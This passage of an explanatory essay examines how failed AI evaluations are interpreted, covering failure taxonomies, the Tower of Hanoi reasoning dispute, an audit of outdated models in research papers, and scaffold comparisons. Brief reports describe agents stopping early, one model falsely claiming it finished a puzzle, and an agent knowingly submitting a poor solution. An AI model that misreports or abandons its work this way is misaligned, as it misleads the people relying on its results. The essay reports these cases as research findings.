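The blog post *My Bet* describes a recurring cycle in which critics find tasks a model fails, a bigger model solves them, and the critics move on to harder ones. This pattern is a good reason to distrust predictions that no language model will ever do a task. But it does not show that the smaller model could have succeeded with a better prompt, since the bigger model may have acquired the ability in training.

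### Finding the cause in the transcript

A tester needs to know what went wrong before judging how likely a capable model was to fail. METR's guidelines sort failures in a transcript into spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs, according to how easily someone could fix them.

A failure is spurious if it has an easy and general fix. Failures caused by bugs in the agent, the task or the testing system always count as spurious. When the cause is a habit of the model, METR gives three signs that the failure is spurious: an attentive person with no special expertise could notice and correct the mistake, a language model could learn to recognise it reliably, and it keeps recurring in the same direction. The expense agent that fills in the form and then waits for approval shows all three signs, and adding a line to its instructions would probably fix the problem.

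After a spurious failure, METR lets testers fix the fault and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. The last option is the most generous and the hardest to justify, because the agent might have made another mistake later. If the expense agent never submitted the form, the tester should still check whether it got the fare right.

A real failure has no obvious fix. METR's examples include reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept, forgetting the goal, and failing to use information from earlier in the run. A warning in the prompt may correct an agent that always underestimates how many tokens a method will need. But if its estimates are sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low, no simple warning will help, so METR counts the failure as real. Testers should still try to fix real failures on practice tasks, but they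 count any that remain in the final test.

Some failures involve a tradeoff, where a fix for one task may make the agent worse at others. Examples include agents that spend too many tokens on checking, agents that abandon an approach too soon or stick with it too long, and browsing tools that misread a few unusual websites. METR allows testers to patch these failures in the final test, or to work on them beforehand and count only those that remain. The choice can change the score, so testers need to state which rule they followed when they publish a result.

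Under Bayes' rule, a spurious failure has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change the estimate, whereas a real failure in a sound test should lower it a good deal. How much a tradeoff should count depends on the claim being tested. If a browsing tool cannot read one company's expenses page, that company can add a special rule for the page, so the failure is weak evidence about what an agent could do there. It is stronger evidence against a claim that the agent can handle any website it encounters.

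When METR published the scheme in 2024, it had not yet used it for a full evaluation or tested whether the classes behave as it expected. Researchers have since proposed other ways of sorting failures, and *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions two. MAST classifies faults in the design of multi-agent systems, the coordination between agents and the checking of their work. AgentErrorTaxonomy assigns a single agent's errors to parts of the system such as memory, planning and action. The paper itself sorts failures by the capability involved, such as tool use or instruction following. These schemes classify failures by where they arise, so they do not test METR's distinction between failures that are easy to fix and those that are not.

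Yang and colleagues tested how many failures a better scaffold could remove. They built a program that reads the transcripts of failed runs, diagnoses the problem and rewrites the scaffold. Across seven routine business tasks, each tested with three small models, it produced a significant improvement in 16 of the 21 combinations. The more capable small models gained about three times as much as the less capable ones. This suggests that spurious failures are hard to separate from underlying ability, although METR describes them as unrelated to it, because a model needs some ability to benefit from a fix. When a fix does not work, the failure may have been real, or the model may have been too weak to use the fix.

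### Early failures hide later skills

Filing an expense claim takes several skills in sequence, so an agent that fails at the first is not tested on the others. If it cannot get past the login page, the run provides no evidence about whether it can work out the fare.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in models from 2025 and earlier. The researchers gave the models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. They derived five levels of skill from the transcripts: using tools, planning, adapting when a plan fails, keeping to the facts at hand, and common sense.

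The weaker models mostly failed at the first two levels. When asked to find customers in the "gold" or "platinum" loyalty tiers who had urgent support tickets, Amazon's Nova 1 Pro searched for tickets from a customer whose ID was "gold". The stronger models used the tools well but failed to infer what wasn't stated. When GPT-5 had to pick out the tickets about returns, it missed one from a parent who wanted a refund for a child's unauthorised purchase. The parent had mentioned that the package had arrived, which made the request a return.

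Nova 1 Pro's mistake does not show whether it would have understood the parent's message. Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks, gets past the tool stage in 20% of them, and fails them all. Only about ten of the tasks tested any later skill, so zero out of 50 is much weaker evidence about its common sense than it looks.

Some failures were harder to classify. A customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", but the shop's database spelled the name "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with the space, found nothing and told the customer that the shop did not stock the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as odd and tried other searches. Coping with such inconsistencies is part of the job because real databases are full of them, though a tester could call the spelling a bug in the task and discount the failures.

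Ritchie and colleagues based the hierarchy on their own reading of the transcripts. They say that its levels overlap and that even strong models sometimes misuse a basic tool. To test directly whether a weak model has a later skill, a tester would have to give it correct results for the earlier steps, as *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* proposes.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a major failure of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested the models on four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. The best known was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which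 is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

The models solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also started to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

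Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, blamed the failures on the design of the tests. The clearest fault was in River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river without leaving any actor with someone else's agent. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues included such puzzles and counted them as failures. In METR's terms, these failures are spurious because they result from a bug in the task. Able and unable models are both certain to fail, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

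Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens, or stopped early to avoid running out. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves takes 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, and the token limit was 64,000. In another user's replication, one model had written "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". An agent that stops early with tokens to spare is one of METR's standard examples of a spurious failure.

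Neither explanation fits the failures at eight disks. The list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes in the revised text that the models collapsed well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues also revised their paper. They dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and pointed to the transcripts, where the first wrong move with eight disks typically came at around move 40 of 255. A model that was only saving space would have made correct moves and then stopped. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a similar run on seven disks by a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model played correctly up to move 22, then put a large disk on a smaller one, continued with illegal moves, and at move 63 reported that it had finished a puzzle that takes 127 moves.

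In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of the answers explained the failures, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, so that no answer had to be long, and ran each size of puzzle ten times. The model still failed consistently on Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. But it did well on River Crossing once they removed the impossible puzzles, and it reliably solved one with 100 pairs. That puzzle used a boat for four, which makes it much easier, and the model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Because they used a different model, their results do not show what the models in the Apple study would have done.

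Lawsen also asked models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for 15 disks. Several wrote one that works, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the original study, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could produce the method. But the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that solutions probably appear in the training data. The models may therefore have memorised the program, and writing it does not show that they could carry out the moves themselves.

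Later work suggests that the models had trouble with carrying out a long procedure accurately, which does not require a breakdown in reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that tiny errors build up inside the model until they push it to a wrong token. Their formula gives accuracy in terms of the length of the task, c, a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which errors can plausibly go, q. When q is 2, it reduces to

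accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. Steady noise can therefore cause a steep fall in accuracy without the model ever losing the method. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight kinds of task with three models, and it mostly fitted well but failed completely in one case. A good fit shows that a sudden collapse in accuracy is weak evidence for a sudden collapse in reasoning, although it does not prove that the mechanism is right.

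If a model fails because it has trouble carrying out the steps, a better scaffold should help, and it did in tests by Pushkin and Abbé, one of whom works at Apple. OpenAI's o4-mini made few errors on the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks when it had the method and made each move in a separate call, and voting could correct most of those errors. On Checkers Jumping, where voting had failed, they had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed. It then solved puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, whereas making each move in isolation had failed beyond 11. METR's definition of a real failure includes failures that only an elaborate scaffold can fix.

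How to classify the remaining failures depends on whether the model may use tools. METR counts difficulty with mental logic as a real failure when the model has no alternative, but as a tradeoff when it could have written code instead. Shojaee and colleagues banned tools and compared this to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The ban is a reasonable way to study unaided reasoning, and some of the failures they found were real failures of that ability.

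Tools still make a large difference in newer models. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 on logic problems that require many steps in sequence. Without tools, Sol 5.6 solved 1 of 100 problems at the greatest depth and Opus 4.8 solved none. With a tool for running code, accuracy at that depth was 88%. The failures without tools are therefore very weak evidence of what an agent with a command line can do.

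## Which model was tested and how the result was reported

Even a real failure in a sound test is evidence about only one model, run with particular settings on a particular date. Readers often see the result later as a claim about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical medical study. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024, without tools, web search or reasoning. Their abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract or the news story cannot tell that much stronger models were available at the time of the test.

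Gringras and Salahshoor audited thousands of academic papers to find out how common these conditions are. They did not track press coverage or citations of the results, so the last step of the example is a plausible guess.

### How the audit measured the gap

The study searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" and "Claude". From the 112,303 records returned, it kept 18,574 papers in which researchers had tested at least one named language model on an applied task in a field such as medicine, law or education and reported a numerical result. A DeepSeek model sorted the papers and extracted the details, mostly from abstracts, and two people coded a sample to check the model's output.

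To compare the models in these papers, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The scale assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model tested from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. If the best model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 142.0, and the best available model scored 149.9, the gap is 7.9 points.

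The "publication elicitation gap" is the mismatch between the systems researchers tested and the systems a reasonable reader today would take their paper to be about. Part of the gap is time lag, which arises when a better model has come out by the time of the test. Another part is tier lag, which arises when researchers test a cheaper model, such as GPT-4o mini, although its developer released a stronger one, such as GPT-4o, within 90 days of it. The rest comes from settings that the paper leaves out, such as whether the model could use tools.

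### How far the tested models lagged

Among the 12,668 papers whose model had a score, the median gap was 10.45 points. This is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models separated by a major version and a product tier. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year. The best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models researchers tested improved only about two-thirds as fast. In the first quarter of 2026, the model they tested most often was still GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024.

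The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of the test. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points if those tests took place on the day of publication, and 3.83 if they took place a year earlier. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median was only 3.52. The assumed dates may be too late for many papers, or researchers who record the date may be more careful in general and choose newer models. The audit's data cannot distinguish these explanations.

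Vague model names cause a similar problem. About 2,700 papers mention "ChatGPT" with no version, and Gringras and Salahshoor count this as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, even in papers from 2026. Leaving those papers out reduces the median gap to 7.49. Assuming instead that the researchers used the best model available in ChatGPT at the time, on any subscription, reduces it to 2.21. That figure is probably too low, because when Gringras and Salahshoor checked 75 such papers with tests from after GPT-4o's release, 46 had used an older model. But the GPT-3.5 Turbo assumption overstates the gap. In 189 papers where the full text named the model, the true gap was smaller than the assumed one in 119 and never larger.

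The figure for tier lag is even weaker. In 4,014 papers, the tested model had a stronger sibling, and the median difference between the two was 12.63 points. But in 2,588 of these papers, the two models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart, the maximum allowed. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, and using that date excludes the pair and cuts the median to 8.54 points. On an alternative index from the firm Artificial Analysis, the median difference is zero.

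A separate audit of medical research supports the general finding with a simpler measure. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, used 11,628 records to measure the time between the release of the newest model a study named and the study's publication. This gap rose from about four months in 2023 to a year and a half in 2026. Randomised trials, usually the most trusted kind of medical study, tested models that were a median of 4.6 quarters older than those in other studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this to the researchers' choice of model rather than the time trials take.

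Papers also seldom explain how the researchers ran the model. Among 1,044 papers on models capable of reasoning, only 2.2% specified in the abstract whether reasoning was on, and 21.2% did so in the full text. Only 5.6% of the full texts on models that can use tools disclosed whether the model had any. Without these details, a reader cannot judge how likely a capable model was to fail the test. Some of these models may have had reasoning on or tools available even though the paper did not mention it.

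### Conclusions about AI as a class

In an estimated 52.5% of abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%), the conclusion is about AI or language models as a class rather than the models tested. The DeepSeek model flagged just over 40% of abstracts as having such a conclusion, but it missed about a quarter of those that the human coders found, so Gringras and Salahshoor corrected the figure upwards. The odds of a class-level conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

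Researchers who test a dozen leading models have some basis for a general conclusion, but the audit puts them in the same category as researchers who test a single weak model. A stricter measure counts only papers with all three of these faults: a gap of at least 12 points, weak or undisclosed settings, and a general conclusion with no human comparison. In the fields where a human comparison would be expected, 8.9% of papers had all three. The share rises to 36.8% if either a general conclusion or a missing human comparison counts as the third fault.

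Researchers can report an old test without misleading anyone. *Accuracy, readability, and bias of GPT-4o mini responses to oculoplastic patient questions*, a study of answers to patients' questions about surgery around the eye, names the model in its title. It gives the test date, 16 September 2024, about two years before the paper's final revision, and warns against applying the findings to other models.

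Some conclusions also remain valid after the tested model is outdated. *One Run Is Not Enough* (November 2026) reports results for GPT-4o and three cheaper OpenAI models from the spring of 2025. The researchers do not claim that newer models are equally unstable, but they maintain that a single run is an unreliable basis for judging any model. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) also distinguishes between the age of a model and whether a claim based on it still holds.

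### The illustration of compounding losses

Gringras and Salahshoor also try to show how an old model and weak settings could together lower a score. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real software bugs, and apply nine downgrades that each keep some fraction of the performance. The fractions multiply to about 0.12, which leaves a score of 9.9%. Small losses compound quickly in this kind of calculation, since nine steps that each keep 90% leave only 39%.

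The 12% figure is weak evidence about any real study, because nobody ran the final configuration and four of the steps change the model as well as the setting they are supposed to measure.

| Downgrade | Fraction kept | Change of model in the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4 |
| Tier | 0.88 | Claude Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Scaffold | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
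| Tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

The fractions for these four steps alone multiply to 0.29. The scaffold step removes almost half of the performance. Some of that loss must come from the older model, but the calculation cannot show how much. Only three of the nine fractions come from direct measurements on this benchmark. Gringras and Salahshoor interpolated the other six from the nearest published comparisons.

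Multiplying the fractions also assumes that the losses are independent. The model uses tools through the scaffold, so an agent that loses both may do little worse than one that loses only the scaffold. The product of those two fractions is 0.37, but the agent would keep 0.53 if the losses overlapped completely. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge both problems and offer the calculation only as an illustration. Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model fixed are a better guide to how much settings reduce performance.

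### What happened when researchers reran reported failures

Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the studies, and they concede that a test on an outdated model can still lead to a correct conclusion.

If old models were the main reason for reported failures, papers with negative conclusions might lag further behind the best available model than papers with positive ones. The researchers tested this in 12,660 papers. After adjusting for field, year and journal, they found that the negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the best available model. The 95% interval runs from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away, so the test did not reject the null hypothesis of no difference. The interval also makes a large difference in the expected direction unlikely, although the labels for positive and negative conclusions were less reliable than the researchers had planned.

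This test compares papers about different tasks, so one paper may report that an old model succeeded at something easy, and another that a new model failed at something hard. The average gap could then be the same for both kinds of conclusion, even if many of the old failures would disappear on a newer model. Finding out whether they would requires rerunning the same tasks on a newer model.

Newer models have overturned the claim that language models cannot plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks of eight types, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, and checked every plan with a program. The tasks were much harder than those in the usual test for language models, with up to 477 blocks where the older test had at most five. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and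 Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234. GPT-3.5 attempted the same tasks as the newer models, so an easier test cannot explain the improvement.

Parts of the original criticism still hold. Earlier critics had argued that models rely on familiar words, and when Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings, GPT-5's score fell to 152 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 231. The conventional programs also need far less computing power and are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

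In another case, the failure persisted in newer models. Spracklen and colleagues had found that models from 2023 and 2024 often recommended software packages that do not exist, which lets an attacker register an invented name and publish malware under it. Commercial models invented packages in 5.2% of package mentions on average, and the best model did so in 3.59%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and found rates from 3.63% to 5.02%. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, changed the most. They had averaged 21.7%, but the only one Churilov tested, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.80%.

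Churilov tested newer models but did not set them up to perform at their best. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini are cheaper tiers, GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning to save money, and the two Claude models ran without extended thinking. Churilov also did not test agents that could look packages up, an ability that might remove the problem entirely. The rerun is good evidence that models used this way still fail, but much weaker evidence that current AI cannot avoid the failure.

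A third rerun suggests that the format of the test mattered more than the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues had reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the study's 60 reference cases to six leading models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). With the original prompts, the models chose an acceptable level of urgency 81.8% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT Health (80.0%).

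The results for the four clear emergencies depended heavily on how the models had to answer. With the original multiple-choice prompt, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses. This rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, but was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter. All the free answers counted as errors advised the patient to be seen the same day, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. The scoring placed this advice in the category "within 24–48 hours".

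The 51.6% is not directly comparable with these figures because it covers 16 variants of each emergency. ChatGPT Health had made one error in four on the versions that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their rerun does not show that the product is safe.

A newer model sometimes fails because the task lacks the necessary information. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) repeated a 2025 experiment in which a model wrote autobiographical entries about days in a real person's life. Two models from 2026 received the same inputs, and their entries failed a check against the record on all 60 days sampled. The inputs for each day included little more than a quotation, so no model could have known what happened, though a better one might have declined to invent it.

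These reruns are too few and too varied to estimate how often old failures disappear. Some reruns are also becoming impossible. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that when researchers tried to query the fifteen models the study had originally named, ten were no longer available. Corrêa and colleagues could run GPT-3.5 beside a newer model, but nobody can make that kind of comparison once the old model is unavailable.

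### A proposed reporting checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test language models. Its items include the exact model version, the date and method of access, the reason for choosing that model tier, and any comparison with people or other systems. Other items cover reasoning, tools, scaffold, prompts and the number of runs, and the last is whether the conclusion matches the evidence. Existing guidelines, such as CONSORT-AI for clinical trials, do not cover the common case of researchers trying an off-the-shelf model on a task.

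The core requirements are to report the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and what the result is meant to represent, such as the best AI available or only a cheaper tier. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers that omit this information before sending them for review, and estimate that reporting it takes about two sentences. The reporter in the expense example could meet these requirements by naming the model version, stating that it was the developer's cheapest and ran with reasoning off, and limiting the headline to that model.

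This core omits the test date, which is odd because much of the audit's uncertainty comes from missing dates. The checklist's separate specification requires both the date and the model version for review, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two rules. Disclosure also has limits, since researchers can fully describe a poor prompt and still underestimate the model. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat the audit in 2028, but a smaller gap then would not prove that the checklist caused it.

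## How scaffolds and tools change what an agent can do

The same model can score more than 20 percentage points higher in one scaffold than in another, or about the same in both. Researchers have found both results by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it, which the calculation by Gringras and Salahshoor did not do. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the scaffolds do different things.

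### What common scaffolds do

The simplest common design is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", which adds a little written reasoning before each action in the basic agent loop. Because the agent sees each new page before choosing its next click, it can cope with an unexpected page, where a fixed script would keep typing into the wrong boxes. But ReAct has no step that checks an action before it takes effect, or that repeats the original request after the record has grown long.

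Some scaffolds divide the job between a planner and an executor. Starace (2026) tested a typical version in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. The planner, which has no tools, reads the question, writes a detailed plan and restates the format the answer must have. The executor starts with a clean record, receives the plan and does the work. This can stop an agent filing an expense claim from skipping the receipt, or from forgetting by the fortieth step that the claim should be in euros. But the planner has never seen the website. If the plan puts the receipt last and the site requires it first, the executor has to depart from its instructions, and a weak model may not manage that.

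Other designs compare several possible actions before carrying one out. METR describes its own version, Triframe, in a February 2026 comparison of scaffolds. Before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action.

Such checks can make a large difference on long tasks. Suppose a claim takes 20 steps, each proposed action is sound 95% of the time, and a single bad action ruins the claim. A simple loop then succeeds 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. With three independent proposals at each step and a rater that always recognises a sound one, the success rate is above 99%. If the rater picks a sound action only 97% of the time, the success rate drops to 54%. If all three proposals contain the same mistake, which can easily happen when one model writes them all, the extra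 proposals add cost without improving the result.

Starace also tested a design that checks the agent's work later, using a planner, an actor and a rater. The rater reads the finished answer and accepts it or sends it back with a reason. This check can catch an agent that stops early or answers in the wrong format, but it comes too late to stop an agent from submitting a wrong claim.

None of these loops can attach a receipt without an upload tool, and adding a small rule or tool sometimes helps more than a new design. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents repairing software often saved their changes to the project's history before submitting them, so the grader received an empty file. Adding a check before submission raised one agent's pass rate by more than 2%. The paper also reports that agents often tested a statistical model on the same data they had used to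 build it. The language model could test on separate data, but did so reliably only when the scaffold told it to.

### Three scaffolds on the same questions

Starace compared ReAct, the planner-executor and the planner-actor-rater design on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant. The questions require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning, and a program checks the short answers. Each of five models attempted 139 questions three times in each scaffold. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 86 harder questions.

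| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Gap between best and worst | Gap with all runs counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap, 28 points for Opus 4.7, depends on how to count runs that a software fault cut short. Anthropic's servers had begun to return an error code that the client software could not read. This ended 43 of Opus's 258 runs in one of the structured scaffolds and 53 in the other, but none in ReAct. The scores in the table exclude these runs. Counting them as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. The gap would be 14 points if all the lost runs would have failed, and 28 if they would have succeeded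 as often as the rest. The fault occurred in runs where the scaffold had already trimmed old web addresses from the record, so the lost runs were probably long ones on hard questions, and the true gap is probably between the two figures.

Part of the gap may also come from tools. In ReAct, the agent had to operate a web browser page by page, while the two structured scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. This difference could also help explain why agents averaged 22 tool calls per question in ReAct and only 6 in the planner-executor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct measures the combined effect of the loop and the tools.

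The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, so the difference between them is better evidence about design. Their scores differed by about 1 point for Opus 4.7, about 3 for Sonnet 4.6 and about 4 for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro did 11 points better with the planner-executor, and Haiku 4.5 did 26 points worse. On the 53 easier questions, Haiku's score fell from 46% to 23% with the planner-executor. A reporter who tested Haiku only in that scaffold would have seen it fail about three in four of the easier questions and would have had no reason to suspect that the plan was the cause.

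Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among Anthropic's models, this was true on the easier questions once faulty runs were excluded. The gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gap did not shrink as models got stronger. GPT-5.5 had small gaps at both levels, 4 and 6 points, but Opus had the largest gap of any model on the harder questions. A small gap on easy questions may only mean that a strong model gets most of them right in any scaffold.

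All five models ran with reasoning switched off, contrary to Starace's original plan, because the cost was hard to predict. A model that reasons at length before acting already does some of what a separate planner does. A planner might therefore help less with reasoning on, as people normally use these models, but the experiment did not test that.

### Five scaffolds and the effect of chance

Hao and colleagues compared five leading open-source scaffolds on 300 software bugs, all using GPT-4o, now an old model. Between them, the scaffolds fixed 184 of the bugs, but the best one fixed only 147. Fifty-two bugs were fixed by all five. They conclude that the model was able to fix 37 bugs that the best scaffold left unfixed.

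That is a fair statement about the model, but the 37 bugs don't measure what scaffolds contribute. Five runs of a single scaffold would also fix more bugs in total than one run does. Suppose the best scaffold always fixes 120 of the bugs, has a one-in-three chance of fixing each of another 80, and never fixes the rest. It would average about 147 in a single run. Over five runs it would fix about 190 at least once, more than the five different scaffolds fixed together. The comparison needed a control in which the best scaffold ran five times.

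The four other scaffolds each missed between 65 and 82 of the 184 bugs, so they fixed between 102 and 119. The best scaffold fixed 45 more bugs than the weakest, a gap of 15 percentage points that is hard to attribute to chance in a test of 300 bugs. All five were among the top performers of their kind, so in this case even the choice between good scaffolds made a substantial difference.

### Scaffolds that made little difference

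Many programmers use Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. METR normally uses plainer scaffolds, and sceptics have suggested that it therefore underestimates the models. In February 2026, METR tested this by measuring the models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and the plainer ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and the plainer Triframe.

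Neither of the specialised scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, clearly outperformed the scaffold it was compared with. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly resampled its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The second result favours Triframe, the plainer scaffold, but isn't statistically significant. METR also quadrupled Claude Code's token budget to check whether it had been short of tokens, and the result barely changed.

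The transcripts suggest that the commercial scaffolds had no advantage because their designers expected a person to be watching. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do further work, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects that its versions of both products would do moderately better with extra prompting not to give up early.

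The comparison tested each specialised scaffold against the plain one that seemed to suit its model better. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe than in ReAct. The result is good evidence that a simple scaffold can match an elaborate one, but it does not show that every simple scaffold would.

An older experiment separated the effects of scaffolds and training. In 2024, METR gave 195 fairly easy tasks to agents built on GPT-4. The version that had only learned to predict text succeeded on about 5%. Post-training, in which a developer teaches the model to follow instructions and act usefully, raised success by 26 points to about 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, had the model propose eight actions at each step, and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best one.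 Together, these changes added 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained version, so the 26-point figure may be too high. METR also could not retrain GPT-4 freely, so the 8-point figure may be too low. Two popular scaffolds of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's most basic agent with the same model.

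### From poor to competent

These findings would be compatible if most of the gain comes from replacing a poor scaffold with a competent one, and further refinement adds little. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. METR refined a basic agent that already worked, and the gains were small. The experiments with large gains often started from very little. In *Self-Harness* (2026), agents rewrote their own scaffolds, beginning with a minimal one. Pass rates rose for all three models on all three benchmarks, by up to 132% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 20% to 46%.

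Gains over scaffolds carefully designed by people tend to be smaller. Hao and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to write scaffolds for GPT-5 mini in 13 test settings. These scaffolds scored 66% on average, compared with 59% to 60% for the human designs and 61% for the best automated alternative. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, and all but the largest difference could have been chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so pass rates could differ much more if the token budget were tight.

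Starace's results fit less well. ReAct is a competent scaffold by most standards, and METR found nothing better for Opus 4.5, yet Opus 4.7 gained at least 14 points on GAIA's harder questions when Starace replaced ReAct. Different tools may explain much of that gain, but not the collapse in Haiku's score with the planner-executor, because the design that doubled Haiku's score had the same tools.

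So a scaffold is competent only for a particular model and kind of task. This limits the rule's usefulness, because nobody can tell in advance that a planner will help Gemini but badly hurt Haiku's performance. The rule also becomes circular if any scaffold that a better one beats by a wide margin counts as poor, because then no result could prove it wrong. A tester can avoid this by trying a second, quite different scaffold. If the score hardly changes, the first was probably adequate, though both could still lack the same tool.

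The rule implies that anyone reviewing a failed demonstration should check for basic faults, such as a missing upload tool, before speculating about a much better scaffold that nobody has built.

### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

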